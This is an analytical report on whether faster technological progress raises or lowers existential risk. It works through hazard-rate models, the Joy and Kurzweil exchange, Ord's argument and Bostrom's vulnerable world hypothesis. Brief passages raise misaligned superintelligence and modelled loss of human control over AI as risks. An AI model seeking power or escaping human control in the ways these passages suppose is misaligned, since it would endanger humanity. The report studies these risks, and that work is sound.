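# Fast technological progress, the dangers it creates, and whether an aligned superintelligence can stay ahead of them

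## The question and the terms it needs

Technological progress can both raise and lower humanity's chances of survival. New knowledge makes new weapons and accidents possible, but also the vaccines, sensors and safer designs that guard against them. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger when progress speeds up. The prospect of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, makes this disagreement more important because such an AI might do in weeks research that now takes years. If it reliably did what people intended, it could work on defenses, but that work could also lead to discoveries that make further defenses necessary.

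A research system that can design a vaccine in a week could also help someone design a pathogen in a week. Much of the knowledge needed for the vaccine, such as how a virus enters a cell and which parts of the virus the immune system recognizes, is also useful for making a virus more dangerous. The vaccine still has to pass through trials, factories and clinics before it protects anyone, whereas a contagious pathogen spreads on its own. But there are far more defenders than attackers, and they have more money and can prepare before an attack. Faster design doesn't change any of this, so speed alone doesn't determine which side gains.

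### The argument in steps

An optimist about fast progress can put the case like this:

- P1: Technological progress creates dangers, some of them large enough to end humanity.
- P2: The same progress creates defenses against those dangers.
- P3: An aligned superintelligence (one that does what people intend) would speed up the defenses at least as much as the dangers.
- Conclusion: Fast progress need not be fatal.

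The conclusion is modest, since someone could accept it and still think that slow progress would be safer. Even so, it doesn't quite follow from the premises. P3 is about research, but people survive because of defenses that are in place, so the argument must also assume that fast research quickly leads to working defenses. There is a second gap, because defenses could keep up with dangers century after century and still leave a small yearly risk that eventually proves fatal.

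| Step | What would defeat it | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | New knowledge stops yielding new means of mass harm, or those means never reach anyone who would use them | How faster research produces new dangers |
| P2 | Some dangers have no workable defense (one way for the "vulnerable world hypothesis" to be true) | How faster research produces new dangers; What software security and biology show |
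| P3, on speed | Defenses wait on trials, factories and consent while attacks do not | How an aligned superintelligence could keep pace; Why defenses may arrive late; What software security and biology show |
| P3, on alignment | The AI stops doing what people intend as developers improve it | Keeping the protecting AI safe as it is improved |
| Conclusion | Speed raises total risk, or the yearly risk never falls far enough | How the speed of progress changes the total risk; Whether the danger ever falls close to zero |

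If P3 is false as things stand, people might still make it true by slowing particular dangers and speeding up particular defenses, which is the subject of the section "Slowing dangers and speeding defenses".

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of what humanity could have had. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which presents an economic model of progress and survival, uses a similar definition, in which a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to roughly zero. Including permanent loss matters for AI because a system that kept everyone alive under total and unending control might still have caused an existential catastrophe.

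The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add up the hazard rate over all future time and the result is the cumulative risk, X. The chance of lasting survival is then

S = e^(−X)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for a century and zero after that. Then X = 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and S = e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If the hazard rate instead stays at 0.2% a year forever, the running total reaches 2 after a thousand years, and the chance of having survived that long is about 13.5%. (The total can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) After five thousand years the chance is roughly 1 in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. In general, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, S is above zero only if X is finite.

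That is why "keeping pace" is an ambiguous goal. An AI that met every new danger with a timely defense, except for a constant 0.01% yearly risk of human extinction, would be keeping pace by ordinary standards. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and no chance of lasting forever. Indefinite survival requires a hazard rate that keeps falling, fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

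A "time of perils" is a temporary period of high hazard followed by lasting safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe that people now live in one, though they note how little anyone has defended the claim, given its importance. They also distinguish state risk, which builds up while civilization remains at a dangerous level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Much of the dispute about the speed of progress depends on how much of the risk is of each kind.

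### Superintelligent, aligned, protecting

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human being at nearly all the intellectual tasks that people do. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance, which rules out noughts and crosses. Because the definition is about learning, a system that knew no virology today but could master it faster and more deeply than any virologist would have the required ability in that field.

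An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its overseers, or humanity, intend. It matters a great deal whose intentions it follows. Nielsen points out that an extraordinarily powerful and entirely obedient system could do enormous harm serving a dictator, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. He sees the basic issue as how much power the system gives its user or itself. Part of the danger therefore remains even if AI does not go rogue.

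A protecting AI is an aligned AI that people use to find dangers and to design, deploy or enforce defenses against them. P3 is plausible only for an AI in that role. Alignment alone is not enough, because an aligned system that is available to everyone for every purpose will speed up whatever its users want.

### Three races

Writers on these subjects use the word "race" for at least three contests. The first is between dangers and defenses, since someone may misuse a new capability before protection against it arrives. The second is between developers, whether companies or countries, trying to build powerful technology first. The third is between AI capability and AI alignment, since engineers may learn to build very powerful systems before they learn to make them do what people intend.

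This report is about the contest between dangers and defenses, which the other two contests affect. Competition among developers leaves less time for testing and for preparing defenses, and it gives each developer a reason to release systems that a cautious one would hold back. If capability advances faster than alignment, the superintelligence meant to protect people becomes another danger. Even if alignment succeeds, dangers could still outpace defenses, because a malicious owner could use an obedient system to cause harm.

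### From the time of perils to Joy and Kurzweil

Long before modern AI, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen quotes at length, that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He blamed the crisis of his time on how fast technology was progressing. Earlier societies, he wrote, had absorbed faster change by spreading out over a larger area, but technology now affected the whole earth, so that was no longer possible. He expected no general cure, but put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions and asked whether people could adjust quickly enough.

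The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a passage of *Pale Blue Dot*, reprinted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Sagan imagined a progression that might occur on many worlds. Intelligent beings discover the laws of nature, gain the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale, and quickly make devices that can alter their world. Some civilizations survive and others perish. Sagan's survivors get through by restraint. They "place limits on what may and what must not be done", and the passage does not mention better defenses. Later users of the phrase tend to leave out this account of how civilizations survive.

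But elsewhere in the book he gave good examples for P2. *Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan 1994) tells the story of chlorofluorocarbons, inert chemicals that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Two university chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, discovered the danger while doing fundamental research. They relied on measurements of chemical reactions that NASA had helped to fund because Venus has chlorine and fluorine in its atmosphere. Research with no protective purpose had exposed a threat to life on Earth, but only after the chemicals were in wide use. Nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that would follow a large nuclear war, fits the same pattern. Sagan and four colleagues first calculated it in 1982 and 1983, and the nuclear powers had overlooked it while accumulating well over 60,000 weapons. Both cases support the claim that progress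 brings knowledge of how to protect people, but they don't show that the knowledge will come in time.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, applied the general worry to genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. Twentieth-century weapons had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large installations. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a tiny replicating machine could also copy itself.

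Joy considered defenses and rejected them for two reasons. He thought these technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields against them in time, and that the work on shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. His main example was the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's proposal for an artificial immune system to protect the biosphere from rogue replicators. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere, as in an autoimmune disease. He also cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke's guess that a complete missile defense might be possible in a century or so, but only through technology whose by-products would make ballistic missiles look primitive.

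The objection about by-products directly challenges P3, since it implies that a protecting AI would add to the dangers every time it worked on a defense. Nielsen gives the more recent example of brain-computer interfaces, which some people hope would help humanity against a rogue superintelligence but which could also open new routes to misuse. However, Joy asserted the objection as a general rule more than he argued for it. Both of his examples were hypothetical, and he extended the conclusion to genetic engineering without naming any biological defense that would be as dangerous as a plague, which seems unlikely to be true of a stockpile of masks, for example.

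Joy wanted relinquishment, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedents were the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets and would require people to give up some privacy.

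Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real, and wrote that he often found himself defending Joy against people who called them impossible, but he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of a trend toward smaller devices across all of industry, so there was no central project that anyone could close. He also argued that a broad ban would forfeit cures for cancer and other diseases, drive the work underground, and leave terrorists and other reckless people with a monopoly on the expertise.

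Kurzweil did favor what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Engineers could agree never to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also use the "broadcast architecture", a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a replicator must fetch instructions from a secure central server to copy itself. Kurzweil conceded that this is impossible for natural organisms, which carry their own instructions. By his own account, he and Joy disagreed about how selectively people can give up a technology.

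Kurzweil's evidence that defenses can keep up was the computer virus. When self-replicating software appeared, people feared that it would destroy computer networks. An "immune system" of countermeasures developed, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this strengthens his case, because people are more willing to release something that isn't lethal and society defends against it only half-heartedly. He expected a far more intense response to a lethal replicator.

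That answer works only if defenders can respond after the first attacks. A ratio of damage to benefit describes the average outcome, so it can miss the risk of an existential catastrophe, a single event from which nobody recovers. Computer users can restore a wiped machine and patch the flaw, which improves their defenses against later attacks. With a sufficiently deadly pathogen, people might not get a second chance to defend themselves.

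Kurzweil raised a further difficulty in testimony to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2003. He repeated that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers", and complained that writers like Joy pictured future threats being released on today's unprepared world. But he also said that software was almost entirely unregulated, while biology was not. A bioterrorist doesn't need regulatory approval, but defenders must follow drug regulations that slow every step, and they cannot ethically test a defense by exposing people to the agent.

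In those years Kurzweil sometimes made forecasts and sometimes appealed for action. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he told the magazine *CIO*, in a remark that appears in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, also in the Kurzweil Library, he warned that each layer of protection works only up to a certain sophistication of attack, and urged society to give its highest priority to staying "one or more steps ahead of destructive misuse". Defenses wouldn't need the highest priority if they automatically grew along with the dangers, so the more defensible reading of Kurzweil is that defenses can keep pace if people put enough work into them.

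Joy had also written about a race, but he meant an arms race over the new technologies, driven by commercial competition instead of a military enemy. He feared it was perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such races are so hard to end once they begin. He and Kurzweil were partly addressing different problems. Kurzweil wanted defenders to move faster, while Joy doubted that anyone could do so without causing everyone else to speed up.

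In 2000 the researchers on both sides of the contest were human. The prospect that AI will do much of the research has turned the exchange into a practical question. Nielsen writes that if superintelligence were not approaching, he would probably leave the dangers of technology to later generations, since people have coped surprisingly well so far. In December 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that superintelligence was one to three decades away. He expects it to speed up science greatly, but not without limit, because some facts about the world take a long time to observe. A month later Trammell and Aschenbrenner discussed the question at the annual meeting of the Allied Social Science Associations, in a session on policy for transformative AI. They disagreed with the view that anyone who cares about the long term should want slower technology. They argued that under optimal regulation,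 faster progress would probably lower cumulative risk or leave it unchanged.

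## How the speed of progress changes the total risk

Delay raises state risk but leaves transition risk unchanged or even lowers it, so the argument about speed depends on the distinction between the two. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calls transition risk "step risk". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since one could strike in any year, and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of transition risk. Cumulative risk would jump around the time of that creation and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent all later ones.

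Waiting before a dangerous step may give people time to prepare, but it also exposes them to every state risk for longer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book, Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, so he favored patience and considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

Natural disasters add very little to the risk of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, so a century of delay would add a risk of at most about 0.01%. Any substantial danger from waiting would come from things people have made, such as nuclear weapons.

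### A model in which only the technology level matters

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone and leave out any government response. A number, A, represents the state of technology and rises without limit. The hazard rate, δ(A), depends on A and is above zero at every level. One level of technology may include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and good tools for detecting new diseases, and δ(A) is the net result. Acceleration takes civilization through the same levels in the same order, but in less time.

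Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The effect of speed is easier to see if one adds up the same risk level by level. Write Ȧ for the speed of progress, meaning the amount by which A rises per year. Civilization crosses a short stretch of technology, dA, in the time dt = dA/Ȧ, and the risk it runs on the way is δ(A) × dA/Ȧ. Adding up all the stretches from today's level to infinity gives

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

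Speed appears only in the denominator. Suppose that one stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 50 years to cross, which adds 0.1 to X. At double speed it takes 25 years and adds 0.05, so the chance of surviving it rises from 90.5% to 95.1%. The risk falls because people spend half as long in that stretch, while the hazard per year stays the same.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a sudden jump in technology as cutting a slice out of the hazard curve, the graph of the hazard rate over time, so that everything after the slice happens sooner. If the hazard rate is rising, people living through the jump will see the danger increase and may think their chances of long-term survival have fallen. In this model they would be mistaken, because the higher hazard was coming anyway and they have skipped the years that would have led up to it.

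The paper includes a worked example. Today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and for the time being it grows by 2% a year along with technology. Later it peaks and declines, because in the full model a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. The chance of lasting survival, counted from today, is then about 65%. Now let technology jump ahead by ten years overnight. This removes

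0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt (from t = 0 to 10) = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

from X, and it multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. Survival rises from 65% to about 65.7%.

This gain is small for such a large jump. X starts at about 0.43, since e^(−0.43) is about 0.65, and skipping ten years removes less than 3% of it. Most of the risk lies in later decades, and the jump makes them arrive sooner but doesn't shorten them. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on today's hazard rate. If that rate were 1% a year, the same jump would multiply the chance of survival by about 1.12. The 65% is not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several parameters partly to make the curve easy to read.

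The lead also has to last. If technology jumped ahead for a few years and then fell back to its old path, civilization would not get through any range of technology levels faster. It would spend those years at the hazard rate of a more advanced level instead of the old rate, and X would rise if that level were more dangerous.

### When the total is infinite

If X is infinite, subtracting 0.011 leaves it infinite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without the jump. So as long as the hazard rate depends only on the technology level, faster progress either lowers X or leaves it unchanged.

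Unlike a jump, a permanent change of pace can make an infinite total risk finite. Suppose the hazard rate falls as technology advances, with δ(A) = 1/A, and technology follows the path A = (1 + t)^k, where k sets the pace. The hazard rate at time t is then (1 + t)^(−k). (These rates are far too high for t to be in years, but only the pattern matters.) If k = 1, the running total grows without limit, like a logarithm, and the chance of survival is zero. If k = 2, the total, X, is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. A civilization can therefore be doomed by slow progress even if its technology keeps getting safer. Doubling the k = 1 pace, to A = 1 + 2t, would not save it, because the total would halve but still be infinite.

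If technology stagnates forever, the hazard rate stays constant, and any constant rate above zero eventually destroys civilization. At 0.1% a year, civilization would last 1,000 years on average. Returning to a safer age would not solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialization and biotechnological hazards of the past century again, and if this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they complain that the growing literature on the subject has treated stagnation as perfectly safe.

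But surviving forever is an unusual standard, and a person can reasonably care about the next thousand years as well. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and would be 0.5% at every more advanced level. Civilization can't survive forever whatever anyone does, but it would last 1,000 more years on average if progress stopped now, and little more than 200 if it moved quickly to the more advanced levels. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in cases like this, where the hazard rate never falls far enough.

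*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies a world of this kind, in which transformative AI runs the economy and nothing reduces existential risk. In one version of its model, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth raises the hazard by a fixed amount every year. Extinction is then certain, and the growth rate affects only when it happens. If the hazard starts near zero, quadrupling the growth rate halves the median time to extinction. Someone who expects the hazard to keep rising forever therefore has a good reason to want slower progress, since it would delay extinction.

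### Risk from the act of discovery

State risk is only part of the danger. If each new technology has some chance of causing a disaster when people first build it, making the same progress in half the time doesn't avoid this risk, because people still build all the same technologies.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the hazard rate depend on speed as well as on the level of technology. Without policy, their formula is

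δ = c × A^α × Ȧ^ζ

where c is a constant, α sets how much riskier advanced technologies are than simple ones, and ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. Adding up the risk level by level again means dividing by Ȧ:

X = ∫ c × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed of progress over some range of technology multiplies the risk from that range by 2^(ζ−1), because the hazard per year rises by a factor of 2^ζ and the number of years halves. The table shows this for a range that takes 20 years at normal speed, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and so adds 0.02 to X.

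| ζ | Hazard per year at double speed | Years needed | Risk from the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 (half) |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 10 | 0.02 (unchanged) |
| 2 | 0.4% | 10 | 0.04 (double) |

The case ζ = 1 corresponds to the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016 and to his 2024 model of AI risk. In these models each advance carries its own chance of disaster, however quickly the next one follows. Someone who plays Russian roulette five times with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder before each shot, has a 40% chance of surviving, whether the five shots take a minute or a year. But if they die, they die sooner when the shots are closer together. Likewise, when ζ = 1, faster progress doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe for civilization, but it makes any catastrophe happen sooner.

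### Which dangers fit which exponent

The risk from nuclear arsenals is close to the ζ = 0 case. An accidental launch or a failed standoff could happen in any year, and the chance of either hardly depends on how fast physics is advancing. Faster progress reduces the total risk from these weapons if it shortens the wait for whatever makes them harmless.

Engineered pathogens are harder to classify because it isn't clear how much of the danger requires new discoveries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives roughly 50:50 odds that the time of perils requires no further fundamental discoveries in biology. If none are needed, slowing biology would do little to keep the danger away and might delay the research that ends it. If more are needed, some of them will be steps, which people could choose not to take. The paper makes clear that the 50:50 estimate is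 a rough personal judgment.

The case ζ = 1 best fits an experiment that either destroys the world or turns out to be harmless. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Any such risk came with the first test, and delaying that test by a year would not have reduced the risk if the physicists had learned nothing more in the meantime.

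An exponent above 1 means inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together than one after another. This could happen if two of them combine in ways nobody has studied, or if a fixed number of testers and regulators have less time for each. The second reason seems important for AI. A company that releases a new model every two months instead of every six has a third of the time to examine each one, so it needs more testers or faster tests to be as thorough. This is a plausible argument for a high exponent, but nobody has measured the exponent ζ for AI or any other technology.

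Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason why crowding inventions together might help. Some safety measures cover any number of experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether one risky biological experiment is under way or two, so guarding against both at once costs less than monitoring during two separate periods. Protective equipment offers no such saving, because every laboratory needs its own. They warn that their formula gives too much weight to shared measures like monitoring, and they offer the model as an illustration, not a thorough study of transition risk. When they add a government that responds well to risk, acceleration lowers transition risk under a wider range of exponents, but the effect remains ambiguous.

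### Halting and slowing

In the Russian roulette model, stopping after two shots is much safer than firing five, but firing the same five more slowly is no safer. A permanent halt helps because civilization never reaches the more advanced levels of technology, whereas slower progress eventually reaches them all. People who worry about transition risk often treat slowing down as a milder form of stopping, despite this difference. Jones's models do include a level of technology at which it is best to stop, but the speed of progress up to that level doesn't affect the total risk.

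*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI, where the modeled catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes, so it is a case of ζ = 1. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the models already in use continues to accrue.

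On these terms alone, a temporary pause seems to raise the total risk, since it adds months of state hazard and only postpones the step hazard. In Gan's model, safety research can make a pause worthwhile. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI system. The hazard therefore depends on safety knowledge as well as capability, so the same system is less dangerous if developers build it after two years of safety work than after two months.

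Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and only then goes through the same development, the chance falls to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep the monthly hazard below a set ceiling. This large benefit depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses nobody knows. If the research achieved nothing, waiting would only add risk.

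### The safest speed when both risks are present

Civilization presumably faces state risk and transition risk together. Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and suppose that the hazard rate over some range of technology is

δ = a + b × g + c × g²

The first term is state risk, which is there at any speed. The second is Russian roulette, and the third is transition risk that gets worse when people hurry. Crossing the range takes a time proportional to 1/g, so the total risk from crossing it is proportional to

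a/g + b + c × g

The Russian roulette term no longer contains g, so it has no bearing on how fast to go, even though it may be the largest source of danger. The safest speed is the square root of a/c, where the other two terms are equal. If the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the hazard from hurrying is 0.4% a year at today's speed, the safest speed is half of today's, and slowing to it removes a fifth of the risk from those two terms. If the numbers are reversed, the safest speed is twice today's, and speeding up to it removes the same share. If c is zero, faster is always better. If a is zero, the total falls as people slow down, and a complete halt is perfectly safe.

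This toy calculation agrees with the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they explain that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more and more steeply as the rate of experimentation increases. The growth rate with the least total risk can then be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of the same version, they add that this rate "may easily be high", and that below it there is no conflict between more consumption and less cumulative risk.

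In the paper's model, a positive growth rate minimizes risk, but that rate could be well below the present one. Finding out whether it is would require estimates of the state hazard and of how much risk hurrying adds. The result rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy in any world that already contains some danger, which counts against the most extreme form of slowing down. It is much less help in deciding whether AI companies should take two years over something they could do in one. 2PM, a business newsletter, overstated the result when it took the paper to mean that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

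### Safety that runs on calendar time

All of this assumes that whatever protects people speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their basic result holds only for a perfectly balanced acceleration, one that brings forward every influence on the hazard rate equally. They show what can go wrong with an example in which technology always increases danger, while safety improves with the passage of time and pays no attention to technology:

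δ = A/(1 + t)²

The factor 1/(1 + t)² represents policies and tools that improve at a fixed rate, however fast technology moves. Suppose technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. If k = 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5), which adds up to X = 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If progress accelerates so that k = 1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). It still declines, but so slowly that X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

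For any k below 1, X equals 1/(1 − k). Speeding up from k = 0.5 to k = 0.9 raises X from 2 to 10 and cuts the chance of survival to less than 1 in 20,000. Stagnation (k = 0) gives X = 1 and a 37% chance of survival. Stagnation is safer than any progress here because safety keeps improving while technology does not advance. The argument that stagnation is fatal works only if the hazard rate stays constant after technology stops advancing.

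If protection in the example comes from technology itself, the same acceleration makes survival likely instead of impossible. Replacing the factor 1/(1 + t)² with 1/A⁴ makes the hazard rate A/A⁴, or 1/A³. On the slow path, where A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is the same as before at every moment, so the chance of survival is still 13.5%. On the fast path, where A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−4.5), X is about 0.29, and the chance of survival is 75%.

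People living on the slow path could not use their history of risk to tell which of the two worlds they were in, even if they had measured it perfectly. They would have to know why the hazard rate was falling. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to settle the argument by pointing out that humanity has coped so far, because that record comes from a single path at roughly one range of speeds.

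Faster research speeds up only some parts of real protections. It produces computer models of proteins and designs for better air filters sooner, but trust between rival governments still takes years to build. Nielsen's remark that some facts take a long time to observe applies to evidence about what a drug does to patients over ten years. Even a finished design has to wait for factories and permits. The more safety depends on these slower steps, the closer the world is to the first example.

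### Whether the end moves too

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, reached a related conclusion without a model of hazard rates. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord 2024) examines the common argument that progress makes life better, so people should want it sooner. Ord imagines a short burst of faster progress that leaves every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. On a graph of the quality of life over time, this shifts the whole curve one year to the left. Since the curve generally rises, people at almost every date are better off.

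The value of a burst of progress that puts civilization a year ahead depends on what brings human history to an end. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people lose one year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the end, when life is much better. If the end instead comes when civilization reaches a certain stage, such as when someone first builds a device that destroys it, the burst makes the end come a year earlier, and its only lasting effect is to shorten human history by a year. Ord concludes that advancing progress could be good or bad depending on which case is closer to the truth, and that people know so little about this that it undermines the case for advancing progress across the board.

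Both of Ord's endings are certain to arrive, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mainly interested in whether humanity can avoid an ending altogether. If humanity has a real chance of reaching lasting safety, and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, then skipping a year of danger slightly raises the chance that there is no end. For someone who thinks the future could be very long, this would outweigh the loss of a year. There is no such gain in the Russian roulette case, so Ord's worry about a shorter history applies in full.

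An advocate of progress could reply that people rightly care less about the distant future, so benefits today count for more than a loss at the very end. Ord answers, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, that the case for progress would then amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Some people do accept such discounting, so his answer doesn't refute the reply, but it does show that they would be defending faster progress for reasons very different from concern for humanity's long-term future.

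Ord suggests either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or switching to advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds only weak evidence that faster science meaningfully increases extinction risk, and estimates a roughly even chance that it can reduce that risk. It instead recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals, each worth pursuing. This is sensible where the two are separate, as they probably are for most of science. Astronomers, for example, can work faster without making anyone less safe. But in a field where discoveries lead quickly to weapons and protection takes years to put in place, the speed of research helps determine the risk.

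## How faster research produces new dangers

New knowledge threatens humanity only after somebody has found a dangerous possibility, the means of using it have become cheap, and those means have reached a person or group willing to use them. Nuclear weapons meet the first of these conditions but not the second. Physicists worked out how to build a bomb in the 1940s, but building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group appears ever to have had one. Faster research can help bring about these conditions by finding a dangerous possibility, making it easier to use, or producing tools that explain it to people who could not have worked it out themselves.

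### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. They can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

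To show what a black ball would be like, Bostrom imagines that physics let anyone set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long. Colleagues would have had little reason to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would have spread the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have left idle physicists guessing at the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, and governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and raid private homes. Szilard was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make, which he couldn't have known before he and others did the research.

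The long record of harmless draws is evidence that black balls are rare, though it is weaker evidence about new fields. Speed matters even if black balls are very rare. If one invention in 100,000 were black, researchers who invented things ten times as fast would, on average, reach it in a tenth of the time.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom says that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is roughly the present world order, in which states can't watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group from doing something highly illegal, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at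 stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in global output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. That is far short of an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity survived every black ball. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but prefers the lower threshold, because a smaller disaster would already justify drastic measures against it.

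Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since people could give up the dangerous technology or change the world order. He expects little from general limits on research or from efforts to change people's motives. He argues that a general ability to cope with "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He writes almost nothing about the drawbacks of such powers, but warns readers not to infer that the drawbacks are minor.

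### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why it happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | Destruction is so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual manages it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Each has a strong incentive to attack |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many ordinary people and firms | Each gains a little by doing slight harm |
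| 0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter) | Researchers, by accident | The technology has a hidden risk |

A technology that is harder to use can still fall under Type 1 if it is destructive enough. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

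Types 2a and 2b don't require anyone with unusual motives. During the Cold War, submarines that an enemy could not find made a first strike much less attractive, because the victim could still hit back. If tracking them had been easy, each side might have attacked for fear of being attacked first.

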